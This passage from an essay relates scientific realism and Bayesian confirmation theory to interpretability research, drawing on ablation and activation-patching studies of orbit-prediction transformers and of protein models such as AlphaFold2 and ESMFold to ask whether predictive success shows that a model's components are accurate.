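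He also distinguishes two tasks for realists. The first is to show that the false claim in a historical counterexample did not deserve belief, which is enough to answer the counterexample. The second, which is much harder, is to say which claims did deserve belief. This seems a good defence against Laudan's and Lyons's examples, if realists can find the weaker claim each time. But it does not help them decide which parts of current physics to believe. Alai is less optimistic and argues that nobody can tell in advance which claims are essential, though he thinks it unreasonable to expect realists to do so.

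The test needs a restriction on what can replace a claim, because otherwise someone could weaken any claim by adding an arbitrary alternative. "It's April" entails "It's April or the streets are wet", but nobody would call the second statement part of the first. Alai therefore requires a part to have the same subject matter as the whole, so "It's spring" is part of "It's April" and the statement about the streets is not. Vickers requires instead that the original claim contributed to the prediction because it entailed the weaker one. Strevens needed his cohesion requirement to solve much the same problem.

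Vickers raises but does not solve another difficulty, which closely resembles the redundancy of b and c. Suppose a lift fails when the load exceeds 150 kg, and someone predicts failure because Ann and Bob are both in it and each weighs 80 kg. The prediction would still follow if Ann weighed 80 kg and Bob merely weighed more than 70 kg, or the other way round. We can weaken either claim but not both, because two people who each weigh more than 70 kg might together weigh only 141 kg. Testing the claims one at a time therefore suggests that neither exact weight deserves belief, even though the two weaker claims together are not enough for the prediction.

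### Support from many predictions at once

Peters objects to judging claims by single derivations. He examines six interpretations of what makes a posit "working" and finds none satisfactory. One of his examples is the claim that matter consists of atoms, each with mechanical, chemical and electrical properties. A physicist needs only the mechanical properties to explain the random movement of pollen grains in water, and a chemist needs only the chemical ones to explain why elements combine in fixed proportions. Each derivation could therefore use a weaker claim. The claim that a single kind of object has all these properties would then never count as essential, even though it explains why so many different predictions succeed.

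Peters therefore proposes that success supports the claims that unify a theory's correct predictions. His procedure is:

1. Start with the theory's confirmed observations.
2. Consider a claim that is not yet in the set. Add it if it entails more of the set than scientists needed to construct the claim.
3. Repeat until no further claim qualifies.

In Peters's simplified account of Fresnel's theory, the Fresnel equations and the laws of polarisation qualify as essential because each covers more observations than Fresnel used to formulate it. The claim that light is a transverse wave then qualifies because it unifies them. The ether doesn't qualify, because its only extra prediction was that the measured speed of light would depend on how the instrument was moving, and nobody confirmed this. If someone had, Peters would count the ether as essential. The criterion can therefore be used without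 hindsight, but whether a claim qualifies can change with new observations.

The analogous mistake in interpretability would be to search for circuits one task at a time and leave out a component that has a small effect on every task.

Peters admits that his procedure depends on how we divide a theory into claims. Let P be the claim that light is a transverse wave, and let Q be any unrelated claim, such as "the moon is hollow". We can replace P with two claims, Q and "if Q, then P", which together entail P. Now Q belongs to a group of claims that unify the observations, so the procedure seems to support Q. Peters replies that other accounts of confirmation have the same problem, and that scientists have to rely on the divisions that seem natural. This reply is reasonable for physics, which has established ways of stating its laws, but interpretability researchers still disagree about which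 division of a network is natural.

### How support spreads through a theory

So far the question has been which claims a derivation needs. Theories of confirmation address the related question of how much more probable the evidence makes each claim.

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that a theoretical claim rarely entails an observation by itself. To predict the path of Uranus, astronomers needed Newton's laws, the masses of the known planets and the assumption that no other planet was affecting it. When the prediction failed, they could deduce only that at least one of these was wrong. They kept Newton's laws and looked for another planet. The view that evidence tests claims only in groups is called holism. The same problem arises when a prediction succeeds, because it is unclear how much the success supports each claim in the group.

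Patton (2015), in *Methodological Realism and Modal Resourcefulness*, describes the problem of accretion, in which principles that succeed separately may stop making successful predictions when scientists combine them. A realist therefore can't assume that a collection of well-supported parts will be well supported.

The standard modern treatment of confirmation is Bayesian: evidence E supports a hypothesis H if it raises the probability of H. This leads to a puzzle called the tacking problem. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having flu. Fever occurs in 80% of patients with flu and 30% of those without. The overall probability of fever is

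P(E) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4

If the patient has a fever, the probability of flu rises to (0.2 × 0.8)/0.4 = 0.4. Let X be the claim that a coin tossed in the next room landed heads. X has a probability of 0.5 and is independent of flu and fever.

| Claim | Probability before | Probability after | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
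| Flu and heads | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |

The fever therefore supports "flu and heads", although it is not evidence about the coin. By the same reasoning, any success of Newton's theory supports the combination of his theory and an irrelevant claim.

Many Bayesians accept this result but add that the combination receives less support than the hypothesis alone. In the table, the probability of flu rises by 0.2 and that of the combination by 0.1. But if we measure support by the ratio of the new probability to the old, the two receive equal support, because both probabilities double. The claim that the combination receives less support therefore depends on the measure, and even where it holds, it doesn't identify which part of the combination is irrelevant.

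The puzzle is worse if we add the coin directly to the evidence. The probability of "fever and heads" is 0.2 before the doctor takes the patient's temperature and 0.5 once she knows the patient has a fever. This rise is larger than the one for flu on either measure, and all of it comes from the fever becoming certain.

### Genuine confirmation

Gerhard Schurz and Michael Schippers propose to check whether the support reaches the separate claims within a hypothesis. They first divide it into content elements. These are statements that the hypothesis entails, that cannot be expressed as a conjunction of shorter ones, and that contain no replaceable filler. The last requirement excludes statements such as "the patient has flu or the moon is hollow". A content part is one of these elements or a combination of several. The main versions of their criterion are:

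- **Full genuine confirmation:** the evidence raises the probability of every content part that goes beyond the evidence itself.
- **Partial genuine confirmation:** the evidence fully confirms at least one such part in this way and does not lower the probability of any part.
- **Degree of genuine confirmation:** this is the average support for all the parts that go beyond the evidence.

The fever genuinely confirms "flu and heads" only partially, because the coin gains nothing. It doesn't genuinely confirm "fever and heads" even partially, because the claim about the coin is the only element that goes beyond the evidence. The averages also remove the dependence on how we measure support. If we treat flu as a single element, "flu and heads" has three parts: flu, heads and the combination. Their probabilities rise by 0.2, 0 and 0.1, an average of 0.1, compared with 0.2 for flu alone. The base-2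 logarithms of the ratios are 1, 0 and 1, an average of two thirds, compared with 1 for flu alone. "Flu and heads" therefore now scores lower than flu alone on both measures.

The distinction also matters as evidence accumulates. Further symptoms could make flu almost certain, but the probability of "flu and heads" cannot exceed 0.5 without evidence about the coin. Schurz shows that a series of independent pieces of evidence can make a hypothesis almost certain only with full genuine confirmation.

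Schurz also considers explanations that someone could fit to any outcome. One is the hypothesis that God wanted an economic recession and that whatever God wants happens. This hypothesis entails the recession, so the recession raises its probability. But the scheme behind the hypothesis would have fit a boom just as well, so Schurz argues that the recession doesn't confirm the scheme, even partially. Some false theories do better, including phlogiston theory, which correctly predicted several chemical reactions that its supporters had not used in constructing it.

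Similar caution applies to a search that succeeds even on random weights, as Makelov and colleagues' search for a direction to patch did.

The older hypothetico-deductive tradition holds that evidence supports any hypothesis that entails it. Its simple form has the same tacking problem, because if H entails E, then H and X together also entail E. Piecemeal versions, such as Ken Gemes's, divide the theory into content parts and let a success support only the parts needed to derive it. They require no probabilities, which helps when nobody knows what probability to give a theory, but they depend just as much on how one divides the theory.

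### A removal test for claims

Schurz also proposes that evidence supports a particular element C of a hypothesis only if C follows from every combination of the hypothesis's elements that makes the evidence at least as probable as the whole hypothesis does. This is in effect an ablation test on claims, and it has the same weakness as removing a model's components one at a time.

For example, suppose a hypothesis consists of four independent claims, a, b, c and d, each with a probability of ½. By a known law, the evidence occurs exactly when a is true and at least one of b and c is true, so its probability is ½ × ¾ = ⅜. This table shows what happens when we observe the evidence.

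| Claim | Probability before | Probability after | Passes Schurz's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ½ | 1 | yes |
| b | ½ | ⅔ | no |
| c | ½ | ⅔ | no |
| d | ½ | ½ | no |

Claim b fails the condition because a and c together guarantee the evidence, and c fails because a and b do. Yet the evidence makes both b and c more probable. The condition correctly excludes d but groups it with b and c, as single ablations did in the toy model. Schurz's condition therefore seems too strict for redundant claims, but the definitions of genuine confirmation still work here because they use the probabilities themselves.

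A success that supports two redundant claims, such as b and c, may support neither very strongly, and it stops supporting one once we are sure of the other. If we learn from another source that b is true, the probability of c falls back to ½, because a and b already account for the evidence.

### Removing a posit and removing a component

Ablation's large advantage over these methods is that a researcher can remove a component from a network, run it again and record the result, without waiting for a better model to show which parts mattered. A historian can't rerun Fresnel's reasoning without the ether, so she has to reconstruct a derivation from what he wrote. Peters, following Duhem, points out that indefinitely many derivations of the same result are possible, depending on which auxiliary assumptions she includes. Which one a scientist used may depend partly on chance, whereas a network's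 computation is fixed by its weights and input.

The success of later physics shows that a theory of light doesn't need an ether, but it leaves open whether Fresnel's own derivations needed one. When physicists gave up the ether, they also revised the rest of their theory, which is more like retraining a model without a component than removing the component from a finished model. Those two tests gave very different results for the encoder of the object detector DETR.

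Both methods can mislead when parts are redundant or when the theory or network is divided into poorly chosen units. If either of two claims, or either of two heads, is enough for the result, testing them one at a time can miss that the result needs at least one of them. A researcher can remove both heads together, and a philosopher can try deriving the result without either claim, but neither can check every combination in a large system. Dividing a theory unnaturally can make an irrelevant claim look essential, as with Q, and dividing a network into heads can split one mechanism into pieces that each look unimportant.

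The result also depends on what stays fixed during the test. Psillos requires any replacement for a claim to be compatible with the theory's other assumptions. Lyons objects that this would disqualify Einstein's theory of gravity as a replacement for Newton's, because Einstein's theory conflicts with Newtonian assumptions about space and mass. An experimenter who removes an attention head must similarly choose whether to hold the other heads at their normal outputs or let those outputs change in response.

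The two kinds of test differ most in what follows from a positive result. A prediction's success gives us a reason to believe the claims it supports. When we find that a correct answer depends on an attention head, we learn something about how the network works, but the head itself isn't true or false. Before a realist could apply the no-miracles argument to a network, someone would have to say what its components represent.

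## What a scientific model's predictive success says about its parts

AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. In CASP14, a 2020 competition that compared predicted structures with experimentally measured ones, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The runner-up's was 2.8 ångströms. Some scientific realists argue that such success would be a miracle if a theory were false. They have some reason to think the same about AlphaFold2. But it is easier to draw a conclusion about the whole system than about any of its parts.

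### A no-miracles argument for AI systems

Some philosophers argue that if the no-miracles argument holds for scientific theories, it also holds for AI systems that predict well. They don't claim that the argument holds, so an anti-realist could accept the comparison and treat it as a further reason to reject the argument.

The argument has to be changed to apply to a network. A network contains no sentences that could be true or false, so the argument's defenders replace truth with accuracy, which even a map can have. Some accounts of scientific representation also require a person who intends one thing to stand for another. The defenders reply by citing theories from the philosophy of mind according to which brain states represent things because of their causes, structure or function, without anyone intending it.

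The final objection is that a network contains no separate theory to which a prediction could be attributed. But theories don't make predictions by themselves either. To find Neptune, Le Verrier combined Newton's laws with idealised planets, mathematical approximations and the Titius–Bode law, a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the sun. The argument is therefore that everything that went into a successful prediction is accurate on the whole. Individual parts can still be inaccurate. The Titius–Bode law, for example, is not even approximately true in general.

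In its simplest form, the argument is that an accurate system would probably succeed and an inaccurate one probably wouldn't, so a successful system is probably accurate. Colin Howson, P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender objected that this ignores the base rate, which is how common accurate systems are. Suppose an accurate system succeeds with probability 0.9 and an inaccurate one with probability 0.1, but only one system in 1,000 is accurate. Among 1,000 systems, about 100 inaccurate ones and at most one accurate one will succeed, so a successful system has less than a 1% chance of being accurate. A realist can't just assume that accurate systems are common, because anti-realists deny it.

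Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed a repair in 2018, which is to estimate the base rate from how often systems succeed. Suppose 30% of the systems in some field do, and let x be the share that are accurate. Then

0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.3, so x = (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25

P(accurate | successful) = (0.9 × 0.25)/0.3 = 0.75

Success therefore raises the probability of accuracy from 0.25 to 0.75, even though most systems in the field fail. These figures are illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to how often inaccurate systems succeed. The table varies that rate and keeps the other two figures fixed.

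| Chance that an inaccurate system succeeds | Probability of accuracy before success | Probability of accuracy given success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The repair also requires a fair sample of models. Researchers are more likely to publish models that work, so the success rate among published models would overstate how common accuracy is.

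Training explains how AlphaFold2 got its weights, but not why those weights give the right structures. This is a reply to the possible objection that AlphaFold2 succeeds simply because its training kept adjusting it until it did. Bas van Fraassen made a similar point about theories, that only the successful ones survive. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin replied that strict qualifying rounds explain why the Wimbledon finalists are great tennis players, but not what makes these particular players great.

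That reply seems right, but it doesn't identify which weights matter or what they represent. The 0.75 is the probability that the system as a whole represents its subject accurately. It is compatible with many idle components and some badly mistaken ones.

### A weaker conclusion

The same philosophers have since defended a more modest version in *Explaining AI's successes* (2026). It concludes only that a successful system contains quasi-representations, things that would count as representations if they were also about something. Their example is GraphCast, a DeepMind weather model trained on past weather data. AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026) reports that GraphCast beat the best operational forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 targets.

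Suppose a pattern of activity in GraphCast rises and falls with the air pressure over Iceland and affects the forecast there. Philosophers can disagree about whether the pattern is about air pressure or only behaves as if it were. Either way, it could be a quasi-representation. *Explaining AI's successes* presents the quasi-representation version as compatible with both selective realism and anti-realism, because being a quasi-representation can require very little.

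The weaker conclusion is easier to defend, but it is even less informative about components. If a component with no effect on the predictions copied one that the predictions depend on, both would match the same feature of the world. Selective realists want to know which components produced the success, and this argument leaves that question to experiments.

### Whether these models represent anything

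In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan compares machine-learning models to models that scientists deliberately make very simple. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, is a checkerboard on which people move if too few of their neighbours are like them. No real city works this way, but the model supports the true claim that even weak preferences make a city susceptible to segregation. Sullivan favours the view that a model represents its subject if some key translates facts about the model into true claims about the subject. A photograph with inverted colours represents a face as well as an ordinary photograph does, for anyone who knows to invert the colours back.

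She applies this to a network that detects skin cancer from resized photographs. The network's calculations look nothing like a mole, but an interpretability method might show which features of the image the network relies on. Without evidence from outside the model, this shows only that those features could be signs of melanoma. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) also treats deep learning models as highly idealised representations.

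Sullivan accepts that some of a network's internal parts may represent nothing, as long as higher-level facts about the network can be translated. Her account can therefore support the claim that a model represents its subject while leaving open whether each component represents anything.

Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, objects that scientists who use networks rarely make such a translation. They run the network and read off the answer, without treating its parts as standing for parts of the world. He thinks probes and activation patching don't supply one either. They can show that a network uses information about some property, but this explains the network and may not give scientists a usable account of the property.

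Kieval makes an exception for networks whose designers build in knowledge of the subject. AlphaFold2's designers, for example, built in the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Real distances between amino acids obey this rule, so a network with the constraint is more likely to learn something true about proteins. This seems a good reason to trust AlphaFold2 more than a general-purpose network with the same score. It gives us reason to expect that some of the network's components are accurate, but it doesn't identify them.

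### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

One premise of the no-miracles argument is that inaccurate systems rarely succeed. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a possible exception in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, each showing the motion of the planets in a different solar system. On new solar systems, its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

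They then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system. Its predictions of the remaining forces were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they searched for the formula that best described the forces the model predicted. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², but for one sample of solar systems the best formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which depends on only one of the masses and not on distance. Each of the five samples gave a different formula. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

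The study is strong evidence that a model can predict orbits accurately without having learned the law behind them. It is weaker evidence against the no-miracles argument, which concerns accuracy about what the system predicts, because the model predicted positions and the study tested it on forces. Johannes Kepler correctly described orbits as ellipses long before anyone had a law of gravitation. Vafa and colleagues also tested how the model learns a new task, not which components produce its original predictions.

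Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the model received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting vector, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only partly, and a linear probe on the learned vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86.

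Researchers trained new transformers on exact coordinates, adding noise to make the models more robust to their own errors. They also varied how many positions a model could use, then used linear probes to search for the force on the planet and for the numbers that fix the shape and orientation of its elliptical orbit.

| Positions the model can see | R² for force | R² for the ellipse | Error in long forecasts |
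|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

The model that represented Newton's quantities more precisely predicted less accurately, so prediction error wouldn't have helped anyone find it. The other model seems to have learned a different fact about the orbits, that they are ellipses, which is also true.

This evidence comes only from probes, which can find information that a model doesn't use. The force result is also less impressive than it looks, because the sun never moves in these simulations and its pull always follows the same formula. The force therefore depends only on where the planet is, and a network could carry a force signal just by transforming its input. To find out whether either model relies on these quantities, researchers would have to remove or change them.

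In a follow-up study, *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) show how a part can matter in training but play no role in the finished model's predictions. They attached an extra output to an orbit model and trained it to report the planet's angular momentum, a quantity that stays constant along an orbit. The model forecast positions better than one trained without the extra output, but removing that output after training would not change the forecasts, because the model doesn't use it to make them. They also warn that a better physical readout doesn't automatically make long forecasts more reliable.

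In a second family of models, which predict the motion of pendulums and springs from images, Christou and colleagues routed the forecast through a component that learns the system's energy. The average error in a simple pendulum's angle over 400 steps fell from 0.88 to 0.22 radians. The forecast depends on this component by design, since the model has no other way to advance it. But the component also received extra training on simulated accelerations. Compared with a control trained on the same labels, the advantage of using energy depended on the system and the measure.

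The "fractured understanding" hypothesis in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) fits many of these results. Under this hypothesis, networks often track real regularities, but in variables that don't match the natural ones, and in pieces that each work locally. If so, searching a network for Newton's variables could fail even when its parts are accurate about something.

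### Changing the parts of protein models

Biochemists know a good deal about what determines the correct prediction for a protein, so researchers can compare a model component's effect with that independent knowledge.

John Jumper and colleagues tested AlphaFold2's design in their 2021 paper by training versions of it with parts missing. One part was recycling, which feeds the predicted structure back into the network for another pass. Another was a form of attention that works with positions in three-dimensional space. Leaving out either made the predictions modestly worse, but leaving out both did more harm than any other change they tried, much as with b and c in the toy model. Like other tests by retraining, these show what helps a network learn the task, not what the finished AlphaFold2 depends on. They also provide little evidence about whether the parts are accurate. Recycling, for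 example, is a useful procedure, not a claim about proteins that could be right or wrong.

In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) experimented instead on finished models: ESMFold, Boltz-1 and OpenFold, a reimplementation of AlphaFold2. Each model keeps one vector for every amino acid and another for every pair, and updates them over 48 blocks. Lu and colleagues studied whether a stretch of protein folds into a helix (a coil) or a hairpin (two strands side by side). They copied the model's activity on a protein with one shape, the donor, into its run on a protein with the other. Replacing both sets of vectors in every block produced the donor's shape in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts.

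They then patched one block at a time in the cases that had worked. In ESMFold and OpenFold, the vectors for single amino acids mattered in early blocks and the vectors for pairs mattered in later ones. To find out how the information got from the single vectors to the pair vectors, they patched the single vectors in ESMFold's first block and removed the connection from single vectors to pairs in 15 blocks at a time. Hairpins almost never formed when the removal began in the first few blocks, but formed as often as before when it began after block 12. Removing the connection from pairs to single vectors early on had little effect, so the loss of hairpins wasn't just general damage.

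This shows that the early connection is needed for the patch to work. Lu and colleagues tested whether the connection carries information about electric charge. They computed a direction for charge by subtracting the average activity on negatively charged amino acids from the average on positively charged ones. Adding this direction to the activity on one of two neighbouring helices and subtracting it from the other made the models predict hairpins. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge in this way moved them about 10 ångströms further apart in the predicted structure. Random directions of the same size had weaker effects.

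Real opposite charges also attract and can hold a hairpin together. The prediction therefore changes in the direction that physics would suggest, which is much better evidence that a part tracks something real than a successful probe would be. Lu and colleagues found a similar match for distance. They trained a linear probe to read the distance between two amino acids from the pair vectors in late blocks. Moving the vectors towards shorter distances brought the strands together and produced hairpins.

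But these interventions add a strong signal, and a model can respond to a signal that it doesn't normally rely on, as Makelov and colleagues showed for dormant directions in GPT-2. The experiments therefore don't establish how much any correct prediction depends on charge. Some altered structures also had broken chains or atoms too close together, and Lu and colleagues concede that there is no evidence that the original amino acids would adopt the new shape.

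They also translated pair vectors from one model into another's format and patched them in. When OpenFold's vectors went into ESMFold, hairpins formed in about 15% of cases at best, compared with 22% for ESMFold's own vectors. Agreement between separate models is some evidence that they represent something real, but models that learn from largely the same known structures could also share mistakes.

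Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, compared many more internal connections with known biochemistry. They used sparse autoencoders to divide ESMFold's activity into features, had a language model label 8,567 of them, and used integrated gradients to estimate which features affect which later ones. Removing an earlier feature changed its later partner 1.42 times as much as a matched control edit did, which is a fairly small difference.

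Known biochemistry supported about 73% of the connections. The table gives two that it supported and two that it did not.

| Earlier feature | Later feature | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leucine | Contact between distant parts of the chain | supported | Leucine tends to lie inside the protein, where distant parts meet |
| Glycine | Contact involving glycine | supported | Both features concern the same amino acid |
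| Contact within a helix | Valine | rejected | Valine tends to disrupt helices |
| Glycine and histidine | Bonds between pairs of cysteines | rejected | These bonds require cysteine, which neither supplies |

The rejected connections were among the most strongly attributed of their kind, so a strong effect doesn't guarantee that a connection makes biochemical sense. ESMFold may still be right in these cases, though. The language model may have mislabelled a feature, or the connection may reflect a statistical pattern that biochemists haven't described. The supported connections are uncertain too, since it's easy to find a plausible explanation for many pairs of features. The removal test measured the effect on a later feature, so it doesn't show that the final structure depends on the connection.

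### Needed parts and accurate parts

A component can be necessary for a correct prediction and still represent the world inaccurately. Suppose a protein's stability is the sum of an electrical term and a packing term, with true values of 6 and 4. A model's components for these terms output 9 and 1. The total of 10 is correct and needs both components, yet each output is far from the true value of the term it seems to represent. The errors affect the total only for proteins where they don't cancel. If the electrical term and its component's output both double, the true total is 16 but the model predicts 19. Errors also offset one another in Le Verrier's successful prediction of Neptune.

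A component can also correspond to something real even if the model doesn't need it to make its predictions. This may be true of the attention heads in Geneformer that best matched known links between genes.

Removing a part therefore can't show that it is accurate, and finding that it matches known science can't show that the model uses it. Even Harding's three conditions for representation don't require the part to be accurate. A selective realist would also need to change the part and compare the model's new prediction with what happens when someone makes the corresponding change in the world.

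Lu and colleagues suggest experiments of this kind. A researcher could alter the charge signal in ESMFold, make a protein with amino acids that carry those charges, and measure its structure. If the structure changed as the model predicted, that would support the component's representation of charge. If only the prediction changed, the model's predictions would depend on charge in a way that real protein structures do not.
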